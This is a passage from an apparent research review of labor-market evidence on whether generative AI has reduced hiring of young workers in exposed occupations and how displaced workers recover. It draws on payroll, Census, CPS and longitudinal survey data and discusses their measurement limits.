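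Pay has changed much less than employment. To limit composition effects, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at new hires and people who stayed with their employer. Among stayers, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was also true of older workers, and the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and stock, which are largest in many of the most exposed occupations.

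### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect, though some of their evidence points toward AI. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks outright, with no similar decline where people mainly use it for assistance. Among the most exposed young workers, the decline was sharpest, at about 19 percent, in the states with the highest Claude usage. ADP anonymizes its client firms, so the researchers could not check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that cut hiring. Danish researchers who could check found that adopting firms did not drive the decline in Denmark.

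Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, questioned the earlier 16 percent estimate. One rival explanation is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to the least exposed fifth by 17.9 percentage points without any controls and by 17.8 with the interest-rate control. But the sensitivity measure is based on shocks before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

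Remote work is harder to rule out, because the jobs people can do from home overlap heavily with the jobs AI can do. Controlling for it reduced the estimate only slightly, to 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much of the apparent AI effect on junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same specification on the ADP data, AI exposure predicted the fall and remote work added little. The results probably differ because the data differ, and neither source is clearly better on this question.

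The trends before ChatGPT came out are a more serious problem. During the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It had lost that gain by November 2022 and has since fallen about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that if the fall were only the end of a boom, it should have stopped at the old level. But the relative decline began more than two years before ChatGPT came out and did not speed up afterwards, averaging about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022 and about 0.4 points a month from then until June 2026.

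The estimate shrinks most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education. Once they account for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree, the 17.9-point gap falls to 9.1 points and is only marginally significant. In the larger sample of firms observed since 2021, it falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is not significant at all. Whether one should make this adjustment depends on what education stands for:

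- If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, graduates' jobs are the ones it should hit, and controlling for education removes part of the effect of AI itself.
- If something else hurt educated young workers, such as learning lost during the pandemic, then leaving education out credits AI with damage it did not do.

These possibilities are hard to separate in the data because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35 percent. There is some evidence against the second. Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the most exposed still shrank while the least exposed grew, and the divergence extended to workers up to age 30. A problem specific to recent graduates should not have had this effect.

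There is also a mechanical reason why a general hiring slowdown would hit exposed young workers hardest. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* names a depressed overall hires rate as a major cause of the weak job market for young graduates. Suppose two occupations each have 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25, and in each occupation 250 of them turn 26 every year. One requires a degree, so almost nobody holds the job before 22, and employers must hire 250 people a year to keep the number steady. The other hires people straight from school, so 150 workers already in the job turn 22 each year, and employers need to hire only 100 more. If both cut hiring by a fifth, the first loses 50 young workers and the second loses 20, even if AI has no effect.

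Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this mechanism but see a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the two kinds of job are more alike in how much they depend on hiring. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. But their data make it hard to attribute the whole gap to interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom. An AI effect between 6 and 19 points would fit the estimates, and so would a smaller one if the earlier trend would have continued without AI.

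### Why payroll records do not show recovery

Payroll records identify individual workers, but they show little about what happens after a job loss, because a payroll company has data on a person only while one of its clients is paying them. The ADP study's sample covers about 3 percent of American employees. Suppose firms in the sample lay off 1,000 people, and 700 of them find work within a year. If their new employers were a random selection, only about 20 of the 700 would reappear in the sample. The other 980 people would look identical in the data, although 680 of them would have jobs and 300 would not.

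Studying only the 20 who reappear would not solve the problem, because they are unlikely to be typical. The sample overrepresents large firms and manufacturers and has few employers with fewer than 10 workers, so it would miss a programmer who joins a startup or a designer who goes freelance. It also includes only firms that survived the whole period, which excludes firms that closed and everyone they employed. Those workers fit the official definition of displacement most clearly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar employment trends when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that check covers the number of jobs, not what happened to the workers.

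The 19 percent figure has the same limitation, because young workers missing from ADP's clients may be working elsewhere. The American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, provides a check. Between 2022 and 2024, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in ADP, but by only 2.2 points in the ACS. The ACS gap could be due to chance.

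Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration, where young employment in exposed occupations lagged that in unexposed occupations by 7.4 points in ADP but grew 24.5 points faster in the ACS. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the ACS. Some graduates who would once have joined a bank or consulting firm may now do office work for a hospital or a city government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also contribute, since the 24.5-point advantage falls to 11.2 points in unweighted data. Under either explanation, the shortfall at ADP's clients overstates how many young people are shut out of exposed work altogether, and those who took jobs at hospitals or city governments instead may have lost little.

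### Government records of hires

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census Bureau data set, avoid the problem of a selective sample. The bureau builds them from administrative records that link workers to employers, and publishes the number of hires, separations and employees by industry, state and age group. The data do not include occupation, so researchers assign AI exposure to a whole industry based on its typical mix of occupations, which gives a law firm's receptionist and its paralegals the same exposure score.

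Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used detailed tabulations of these records to study workers aged 22 to 24 in each combination of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, regression-adjusted early-career employment fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it remained stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was a fall in hiring. Hires into new positions and hires to replace workers who had left both dropped abruptly around the release, compared with hires of older workers in the same industries.

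Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but a hiring rate can recover because the workforce has shrunk, even if the jobs have not come back. Suppose an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 200 a quarter, a rate of 20 percent. If hiring drops to 170 and the workforce gradually shrinks to 850, the rate returns to 20 percent, although the industry still hires 30 fewer young workers each quarter than before.

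Tucker tested the interest-rate explanation by estimating how industries had responded to past surprises in monetary policy. On average, AI-exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to them. Monetary policy might still account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025, but these surprises could not explain how quickly hiring fell. Like the ADP study, her study shows some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic, well before generative AI was widely used.

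Tucker and the ADP study both find that the main change is in hiring. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, show that this conclusion depends partly on what counts as a hire. Someone who starts a job in January and leaves in February adds one hire and one separation to the broadest measures. A narrower measure leaves this person out, because it counts only hires who are still on the payroll at the end of the quarter and only separations from jobs that workers already held when the quarter began. Both measures give the same net change in employment but divide it differently between hires and separations.

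Meng and Chen applied both definitions to the relative decline of young workers in exposed industries through 2025. Under the narrow definition, hires account for about 62 percent of the net flow out of these jobs. Under the broad one, hires account for only about 19 percent and separations for 81 percent. The analysis is exploratory because they specified it after seeing their main results, but it still means that the public records cannot settle whether employers hired fewer newcomers or young workers left their jobs sooner. A study that looks only at reduced hiring would miss the young people who had jobs and left sooner.

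### Earlier downturns

Young workers usually fare badly when hiring slows, so it helps to know how unusual the recent decline is. Meng and Chen compared it with the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths. Their measure is a triple difference:

R = (young, exposed − young, other) − (older, exposed − older, other)

Each term is the change in the logarithm of employment. Young workers are aged 22 to 24, older workers are aged 35 to 44, and exposed industries are the top fifth by today's exposure scores. A negative value means that employment in exposed industries, relative to other industries, fell more for young workers than for older ones. The figures below are in log points and cover the 21 states with data for all three periods.

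| | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference (R) | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

Young workers in the industries that now score as exposed to AI lost almost exactly as much relative ground in two periods before generative AI existed as they have recently. When these industries cut back, they apparently cut young workers first. That weakens the case that the size of the recent gap reflects the effect of AI.

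The recent episode is still unusual because it happened without a recession. In both earlier periods, employment of older workers fell in exposed and other industries alike, but this time it grew in other industries and probably did not fall in exposed ones. Meng and Chen also calculated R for 30 windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the recession, and nearly all the values lay between −8.4 and +8.3. A gap of −17.8 is far outside that range. But when they randomly reassigned exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the assignments produced a gap at least as large. Something has happened to young workers in certain sectors, but these data cannot establish that AI exposure is what those sectors have in common.

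Meng and Chen also update the evidence from the household survey (CPS). Between November 2022 and June 2025, the triple difference for workers aged 22 to 25 was only −1.8 log points. The smallest true effect that a study of that size would usually detect was 11.3 points, so the early null results for young workers could not rule out a substantial decline. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the triple difference was −12.7 points. Almost all of it came from growth in the comparison groups, because the number of young people in exposed occupations barely changed. The estimate also shrinks to a statistically insignificant 2 points when every combination of occupation and state gets equal weight, so the survey offers only fragile support for the payroll findings.

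### France and Canada

French data are consistent with a labor market in which newcomers have a harder time getting hired while existing workers keep their jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Contract terminations have also fallen. Total employment at firms that report intensive AI use does not differ significantly from that at other firms, so counts of workers by occupation or company would show little of this change.

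The study covers people aged 21 to 29, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reported that the decline amounted to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and noted that jobs people can do remotely tend to be easier to automate. As with the American figures, this makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. A count of permanent contracts also doesn't distinguish young people who found no work from those who took a fixed-term contract, which would be a much smaller loss for anyone who later got a permanent one.

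Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to a November 2026 Head Topics article, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. If hiring falls in all kinds of jobs, a weak economy is a likely cause. The Canadian finding is compatible with the American results, since an AI effect could be too small to stand out in a general slump or could arrive at different times in different countries. But it is a reason not to treat a fall in junior hiring as evidence of an AI effect unless similar workers in unexposed jobs did better.

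### The person who was never hired

If AI affects employment mainly through hiring, many of the people it harms never held the jobs they lost out on, which makes their losses unusually hard to measure. A laid-off worker has earnings from before the layoff, a date when the loss began, and an employer whose records confirm it. Someone who applied for 200 junior analyst jobs and then became a barista has none of these. Their wage record shows a barista's pay but no sign of the analyst job they didn't get.

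It is usually impossible, even in principle, to say which individuals the decline in hiring harmed. Suppose a university field produces 1,000 graduates a year. Normally 600 get exposed jobs at $60,000, 300 find other work at $45,000 and 100 have no job. After employers cut back, 450 get exposed jobs, 420 find other work and 130 have no job. The cut kept 150 graduates out of exposed jobs, but nobody can identify them among the 550 without one, because 400 would have been in that position anyway.

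Researchers can still measure the total loss by following everyone in the graduating class and comparing them with an earlier class, without knowing who would have got which job. Average earnings across all 1,000 graduates, counting those without work as zero, fall from $49,500 to $45,900. That is a loss of $3,600 a person and $3.6 million in total, or an average of $24,000 for each of the 150.

Economists have used this approach for years to study people who graduate in a recession. Lisa Kahn's *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010) followed white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), linked Canadian university records to tax data on workers and their employers. A simplified version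 of the equation that such studies estimate is:

log earnings = β(*e*) × *U* + effects of region, graduation year and experience

Here *U* is the unemployment rate in the place and year in which a person graduated, and *e* is the number of years since then. The equation has a separate β for each value of *e*, so the βs show how the earnings loss from graduating when unemployment is high changes over a career. Graduates have recovered when β returns to zero, which means they earn as much as otherwise similar people who graduated in better times. Because *U* is the same for everyone who graduated in the same place and year, the estimate does not depend on who was hired.

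Kahn found that each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowered starting wages by 6 to 7 percent, and that wages were still about 2.5 percent lower 15 years later. Oreopoulos and his co-authors found a milder effect, with a typical recession lowering graduates' earnings by about 9 percent at first. That loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. Many graduates had started at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones, though those from less advantaged backgrounds took longer. These losses were large, but a count of displaced workers would not have included any of these graduates because they were all new entrants.

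### What an AI version would need

A study of AI would have to replace the unemployment rate with a measure of how much each graduating class depends on jobs that AI could affect. College major is the obvious basis for that measure, since students choose it before they look for work. A researcher could score each major by the occupations its graduates entered before 2022, then compare exposed and unexposed majors across graduating classes. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* uses this approach for initial outcomes, and its 13 percent earnings loss for the most exposed graduates is larger than the first-year loss in the Canadian recession study.

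Separating AI from other causes would be harder than in the recession studies. Recessions hit some regions harder than others, so researchers can compare students who graduated in the same subject and year in different places. ChatGPT became available everywhere at once, which leaves comparisons between majors, and computer science graduates also faced higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom at technology companies. Researchers could check whether the same majors fell behind in 2001 and 2009, as Meng and Chen's results suggest they would have. They could also use differences in how early local employers adopted AI.

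Students who expect poor prospects may also switch majors or stay on for a graduate degree, so later classes in an exposed major would contain different kinds of people. Kahn dealt with a related problem, students delaying graduation in a bad year, by using year of birth to predict when each person would normally have finished. An AI study could include only students who had declared a major before November 2022, but most of them will have graduated by about 2025, which leaves only a few classes to study.

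The data would need to cover the whole class, including people who moved to another state, went back to school or found no job. Wage records usually leave out the self-employed, so a freelancer could look like someone with no income. If computer science graduates who can't find programming jobs compete with business graduates for other office work, pay falls in the comparison group too, and the gap between the two majors understates the harm.

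Entrants also include people without degrees. In the ADP data, young workers lost ground in exposed occupations that mostly don't require a degree, and there is no graduation record for an 18-year-old who would have started in a call center. Researchers could instead group such people by birth year and hometown, and score each town by the jobs its school leavers used to take. The effect would be harder to detect, because most people in any town would never have applied to a call center.

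Researchers could estimate first-year losses within a year or two of graduation, but the recession studies needed a decade or more to see whether earnings recovered. The class of 2023, the first to finish college after ChatGPT's release, will be ten years out in 2033. Even then, the comparison may be less clean than it was for recessions, which end and so let researchers compare recession graduates with classes from better times both before and after. An AI-driven fall in junior hiring could continue, leaving only earlier classes for comparison.

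## Surveys that follow the same people

Unlike a payroll company, survey interviewers can keep questioning people after they leave a job, whether or not they find another, and can ask why the job ended. But the largest US survey that follows individuals covers only around 100,000 people, while payroll records cover millions.

### How each survey observes a worker

The Current Population Survey (CPS) interviews people at each address for four months, leaves the address out for eight, then returns for four more, which makes the survey a short panel as well as a series of snapshots. Three-quarters of the addresses in any month are due for another interview the next month, and half are due for one a year later. By linking the answers, researchers can see who went from a job into unemployment, or from outside the labor force into a job.

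Four other surveys look further back or follow people for longer. The Displaced Worker Supplement adds questions about lost jobs to the CPS every other January. The Census Bureau runs the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), and the University of Michigan has run the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) since 1968. The National Longitudinal Surveys, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sponsors, follow groups of people born in the same years.

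| Survey | Timing of interviews | Occupation recorded | Reason a job ended | Later pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Eight monthly interviews over 16 months | Current job, or last job if unemployed | Only for people now unemployed | Fourth and eighth interviews |
| Displaced Worker Supplement | One interview about the previous three calendar years | Lost job and current job | Six listed reasons | Current job, next to pay on the lost job |
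| SIPP | Yearly for up to four years, covering every month | Each job | Main reason for each job | Monthly |
| PSID | Every two years since 1997, yearly before | Current or most recent job | Reason the last job ended | Yearly |
| National Longitudinal Surveys | Now every two years, for people born 1957–64 and 1980–84 | Each job | Reason for leaving each job | Each job |

SIPP follows people long enough to show a job loss and the first few years after it. A study of full recovery may need decades of data, which only the PSID and the National Longitudinal Surveys provide. The younger group in the National Longitudinal Surveys was 37 to 42 when ChatGPT came out, so those surveys can't show how AI affects people looking for a first job.

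### Fewer people entering exposed work

The payroll data suggested that employers were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, but could not show where the missing recruits would have come from. In January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used linked CPS responses to investigate this in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They sorted occupations into thirds by exposure and separated workers aged 20 to 24 from those aged 25 to 55. Because some of the groups were small, they averaged every rate over 12 months.

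Among young workers, the share employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Layoffs do not seem to explain the decline, because young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to move from employment into unemployment. The rate at which unemployed people found exposed jobs does not seem to explain it either, because it fell roughly in line with the rate for other groups.

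The main change was among people who had been outside the labor force, a group that includes students finishing their degrees. Atkinson and Yamco calculated how often people entering the labor force find work in their first month instead of becoming unemployed. For young entrants, this rate held steady only in jobs with low exposure. In the most exposed jobs, it has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since a peak in November 2023, a decline they found was not typical of past business cycles.

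Atkinson and Yamco chose not to measure exposure by an unemployed person's last occupation, so their result is more informative about entrants than an unemployment rate by occupation. But it uses month-to-month moves, so it shows that fewer people went straight into exposed work, not what people were doing a year later.

The effect on the whole economy is small so far. Workers aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force, so even if the entire 0.9-point decline had turned into unemployment, the national rate would be only about 0.1 points higher. Atkinson and Yamco also caution that the real cause could be something correlated with exposure, such as education.

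### Longer searches for people who lose exposed jobs

Experienced workers may be having trouble too. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) uses linked CPS data up to May 2026 to compare occupations by the share of their tasks that AI could speed up. The most exposed group, with a share of at least 75 percent, includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers and makes up about 4 percent of the labor force. Unemployment in this group has risen by 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022, compared with 0.4 points in the two least exposed groups. Earlier comparisons of the most and least exposed fifths of workers showed no such gap, possibly because a fifth is too broad to isolate the most exposed jobs.

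Ahn and Carollo, who are economists at the Federal Reserve Board, attribute most of the rise to slower job finding. A standard approximation shows why unemployment can rise without extra job losses:

unemployment rate ≈ *s* / (*s* + *f*)

Here *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. For the top exposure group, these rates have averaged 0.8 percent and 24.4 percent since 2012, which gives an unemployment rate of about 3.2 percent. If *f* dropped to 18 percent and *s* stayed the same, unemployment would rise to about 4.3 percent. The average job search lasts 1/*f* months, so it would lengthen from 4.1 months to 5.6. People who lost a job would lose more income on average, even though employers had laid off no more people than before.

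The unemployment gap between the exposure groups depends on how researchers classify people with no recorded occupation. About 10 percent of unemployed people in the CPS list no occupation or a military one, which has no AI score. Ahn and Carollo filled in many of the missing occupations from the same person's answers in other months. That left about 5 percent, almost all new entrants to the labor force. They gave these people the average score of people with similar demographics and education who had worked in only one month of the survey. With this last step, unemployment in the least exposed group rises by 0.9 points instead of 0.4, and the gap with the most exposed group is halved. The step puts many new entrants in the low-exposure group, although some may have been looking for exposed jobs.

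Ahn and Carollo also measured AI adoption by the share of an industry's job ads that mention AI or machine learning skills. Among workers in highly exposed occupations, job finding fell more in industries with high adoption. This supports a link with AI but doesn't establish one for any particular employer, because the measure is an industry average and the ads describe new hires, not current staff. Job finding among highly exposed workers in high-adoption industries showed signs of recovery in the first half of 2026.

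The linked data also show changes within continuing jobs. CPS interviewers ask people who have stayed with the same employer whether their work activities have changed. Since around 2025, the share answering yes has risen noticeably faster in the group most exposed to AI than in others. An occupation count would miss this because these people still have their jobs. It is unclear whether the change is good for them. A bookkeeper whose employer automates routine entries might get more interesting work, or might learn new tasks in a job that the employer later cuts.

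Ahn and Carollo measured wage growth by comparing each person's hourly wage in the fourth and eighth interviews, which are 12 months apart. Before large language models arrived, wages grew about 0.8 percentage points faster for workers whose exposure was one standard deviation above average. That advantage has since halved. Following the same people removes much of the distortion in average pay that comes from changes in who is working. But the comparison includes only people who had a job and reported a wage both times, so it leaves out anyone who lost a job and was still searching at the eighth interview.

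### Where people go when they leave

*AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, a conference paper by Song, Brand and colleagues, uses the CPS's annual supplement from 2018 to 2024 to study whether workers who leave shrinking occupations move up, sideways or down. Interviewers ask people whether their current job differs from the longest job they held in the previous year and, if so, what the earlier job was. Because people report both jobs in one interview, this method should produce fewer false occupation changes than comparing occupation codes recorded a year apart, though it depends on memory.

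Song and colleagues kept only occupations with an exposure score above 0.5 and used BLS ten-year projections to label them growing, stable or declining. People left all three kinds at similar rates, with 10.1 percent a year leaving declining and stable occupations and 9.5 percent leaving growing ones.

The destinations differed more. The shares that Song and colleagues report for each type of move imply that 38 percent of people leaving declining occupations entered another declining one, 34 percent entered a stable one and 28 percent entered a growing one. Another declining occupation was therefore about 1.4 times as likely as a growing one. Song and colleagues also report that these workers were 5.2 times more likely to enter a declining occupation than a growing one, which overstates the difference. The 5.2 is a ratio of two odds ratios, each of which compares people from declining occupations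 with people from stable ones, after adjusting for the size of the destination occupations.

Their results on pay are also less bleak than the term "mobility trap" suggests. They count a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5 percent higher. About 41 percent of people leaving declining occupations moved up, compared with 34 percent of those leaving stable ones and 31 percent of those leaving growing ones. Among people who went from one declining occupation to another, only 30 percent moved up, while the other 70 percent moved sideways or down.

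These percentages are model predictions for white workers aged 35 to 56 whose education ended with high school, and they describe the typical pay of occupations, not the pay of the people who moved. An experienced legal secretary who becomes a junior paralegal counts as moving up if paralegals typically earn more, even if the move comes with a pay cut. The data also don't separate people who chose to leave from those who were dismissed. The paper is evidence that workers who leave declining exposed occupations often move to other declining ones, but it can't show whether displaced workers recovered.

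### What the 2026 Displaced Worker Supplement shows

The Displaced Worker Supplement covers dismissed workers directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published the results of the January 2026 round on August 27 in *Worker Displacement* (2026). Interviewers first ask everyone aged 20 or over whether they lost or left a job in the past three calendar years for one of the reasons in BLS's definition of displacement, or a similar one. Those who say yes choose from six reasons: the three that count as displacement, a seasonal job that ended, a failed business of their own, and "some other reason". None of the six mentions technology.

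Job losses caused by AI would most likely be recorded under "position or shift abolished". That category accounted for 44.4 percent of long-tenured displaced workers (those who had held the job for at least three years) in this round, up from 37.5 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024). The number of workers in it rose from roughly 970,000 to 1.48 million. But ordinary reorganizations and budget cuts also abolish positions, so the increase is a reason to investigate further, not evidence enough that AI was the cause.

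Office and administrative jobs include some of the occupations most exposed to AI. In January 2026, 29.5 percent of workers displaced from these jobs were unemployed, compared with 18.3 percent of all long-tenured displaced workers. Their reemployment rate was close to the average, at 63.9 percent, because few of them had stopped looking for work. Their high unemployment rate is consistent with the longer job searches that Ahn and Carollo found, but it is a snapshot and could also reflect more of these workers losing their jobs shortly before the interview.

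The drop from 62 to 49 percent in the share of displaced workers who earned at least as much in a new full-time job as in the old one is weak evidence of an AI effect, because the figure often swings this much. It was 46 percent in January 2012, after the Great Recession, 51 percent in 2018 and 65 percent in 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2020). The latest figure is close to the one for 2018, when generative AI was not yet a factor. BLS does not mention adjusting for inflation, so the fast price and wage growth of 2021 to 2023 probably raised the 62 percent figure.

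Of the people back in full-time work who reported their earnings, about 27 percent were making at least 20 percent less than on the job they lost, and 23 percent were making at least 20 percent more. This comparison leaves out about one in six of the people back in full-time work because their earnings were not available for both jobs.

### Technology in the lost occupation

Interviewers for the supplement do not ask about technology, but they record the occupation of the lost job, so researchers can still use the data to study it. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used a near-complete collection of online job ads to measure how much demand for computer and software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They matched that measure to displaced workers' earnings before and after job loss. Workers who lost jobs in the occupations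 where these skill requirements rose fastest had the largest pay cuts. Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

They present a simple model of how this happens. There are two occupations, and the better-paid one requires more skill. A new technology then raises both the skill it requires and the pay of people who can use it. Existing employees carry on as before, but anyone who loses their job has to meet the new requirement to get back in. Let π be the share of the displaced who no longer qualify and have to take the lower-paid job. Displaced workers lose on average if

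π > γ / (η + γ)

where γ is the pay increase for workers who can use the new technology, and η is the original pay gap between the two occupations.

Suppose the better-paid occupation paid $60,000, the other pays $45,000, and jobs with the new technology pay $66,000. Then γ is $6,000, η is $15,000 and the threshold is about 29 percent. If 40 percent of displaced workers no longer qualify, they each lose $15,000 a year while the rest gain $6,000, so average earnings fall 4 percent to $57,600. In the data, as in the model, workers who switched out of the most exposed occupations accounted for the larger losses.

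The headcount in this example need not change, since employers can fill every vacancy with someone who has the new skills. Average pay in the occupation would rise. Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) reports this pattern for 2007 to 2017. The rise in an occupation's software requirements had virtually no correlation with the change in its share of employment, and average earnings grew faster in occupations with larger rises. Pay also became more unequal within those occupations. Someone looking only at counts and average pay would have concluded that technology was good for these occupations, even though people who lost jobs in them were taking the biggest pay cuts.

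It is unclear how well this applies to generative AI. Software in the 2010s mostly made jobs harder to qualify for, but a chatbot that drafts contracts might lower the requirements for some. Displaced workers could then return to their old occupation but face more competition and lower pay. Braxton and Taska's comparison also doesn't include workers who kept their jobs, so the 45 percent is a share of the drop in displaced workers' earnings after they lost their jobs, not of the gap with workers who kept theirs, which is how recovery is defined.

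### Ten years after a technological job loss

The supplement looks back only three years. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study that used the National Longitudinal Surveys to measure earnings over the ten years after a job loss. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they followed more than 20,000 people in two groups, one born in the 1950s and '60s and the other in the 1980s. Over those ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

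If a never-displaced worker's pay rose 25 percent over the decade, from $60,000 to $75,000, a technology-displaced worker who started at the same pay would reach about $69,000, and a worker displaced for other reasons would reach about $72,000. About half of the technology-displaced worker's $6,000 shortfall comes from losing a job, and the rest from losing it in an occupation that technology was shrinking.

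Goldman's economists found that workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and that their real earnings loss on returning to work was more than 3 percentage points larger. They often ended up in more routine jobs that required less analytical skill. Recessions widened the gap in time unemployed by about three weeks and the gap in the risk of becoming unemployed again by 5 percentage points.

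All of these cases involve earlier technologies, so the study can't show that AI has had the same effect. Its results also depend on how Mei and Rindels classified job losses as technological. They identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven employment declines in each decade since 1980 and counted people who lost jobs in those occupations as displaced by technology, without asking workers or employers about the cause. A typist whose firm went bankrupt after losing a lawsuit would count, but an architect replaced by someone trained on newer software would not, because architecture was not shrinking.

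The classification therefore relies on the same occupation counts that Braxton and Taska found unrelated to rising software requirements. It probably puts some people who lost jobs for other reasons in the technology group and some who lost jobs to technology in the comparison group. If losing a job to technology was more damaging, these errors would reduce the 5-point difference. But the difference could also be too large, because shrinking occupations may have employed people who would have done worse after any job loss.

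Lichtenberg reports that cumulative earnings losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers as for others in the technology group. The Goldman economists concluded that worries about new graduates might be overdone, because young people had adapted well in the past by switching occupations. That is reassuring for a 27-year-old who loses an established job and can move into a growing field, but less so for graduates who are never hired, because the study starts with people who already had jobs. Past waves of automation also left plenty of entry-level office jobs to move into, and young workers' employment in those jobs is now falling.

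Alicia Wallace reports in CNN's *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that workers did better if they had spent less time in the lost job or if they retrained. Retrained workers had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of this may be selection, since people who enroll in a course within three years of a layoff probably have more motivation or savings than people who don't.

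### People who drop out of the data

Every panel loses members, and those who leave may be the ones whose lives have changed most. By 1989 the PSID had lost about half of the people it started with in 1968. Researchers found that the remaining sample was still broadly representative, but this is less reassuring for small groups such as workers who have recently lost a job.

The CPS samples addresses, so if a household moves out, interviewers question whoever moves in. Suppose employers lay off 100 people, of whom 80 stay where they are and 20 move. Of those who stay, 48 have a job a year later. If 18 of the movers left to take a job elsewhere, the true reemployment rate is 66 percent, but the linked data show 60 percent. If instead most of the movers were jobless and moved in with their parents because they could not pay the rent, the linked data would overstate reemployment. Young people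 move more than others, and they are also the group in which the effects of AI seem strongest. SIPP, the PSID and the National Longitudinal Surveys try to follow people to their new address.

The Displaced Worker Supplement handles moves better than the rest of the CPS because interviewers ask whoever now lives at the address about the past three years, including whether they moved after losing a job. But the answers depend on memory. Someone who lost a job in early 2023 and quickly found a better one may not mention it in January 2026, which would make displaced workers as a group look worse off than they were. Others may misremember what they used to earn. BLS shortened the period from five years to three in the 1990s, and consecutive rounds still overlap by a year. Anyone with the underlying data can therefore check for forgotten job losses by comparing how many people reported a 2023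 loss in January 2024 and in January 2026.

SIPP has a milder version of the same fault. Its interviewers ask for a month-by-month account of the previous year, and people tend to date changes to the boundary between two interview periods, so job changes bunch up in January. A study matching layoffs to the month an employer introduced an AI system would have to allow for this.

### Too few displaced workers

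All of these surveys include very few displaced workers from exposed occupations. The CPS covers around 100,000 people, so each adult respondent represents roughly 2,700 others. The 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers in the 2026 supplement therefore correspond to around 1,200 interviews, and the 316,000 displaced office workers to fewer than 120. BLS does not publish percentages for groups that represent fewer than 75,000 people, such as long-tenured displaced workers aged 20 to 24, who numbered an estimated 54,000 (about 20 respondents). It also publishes figures only for broad occupational groups, so customer service representatives are not reported separately.

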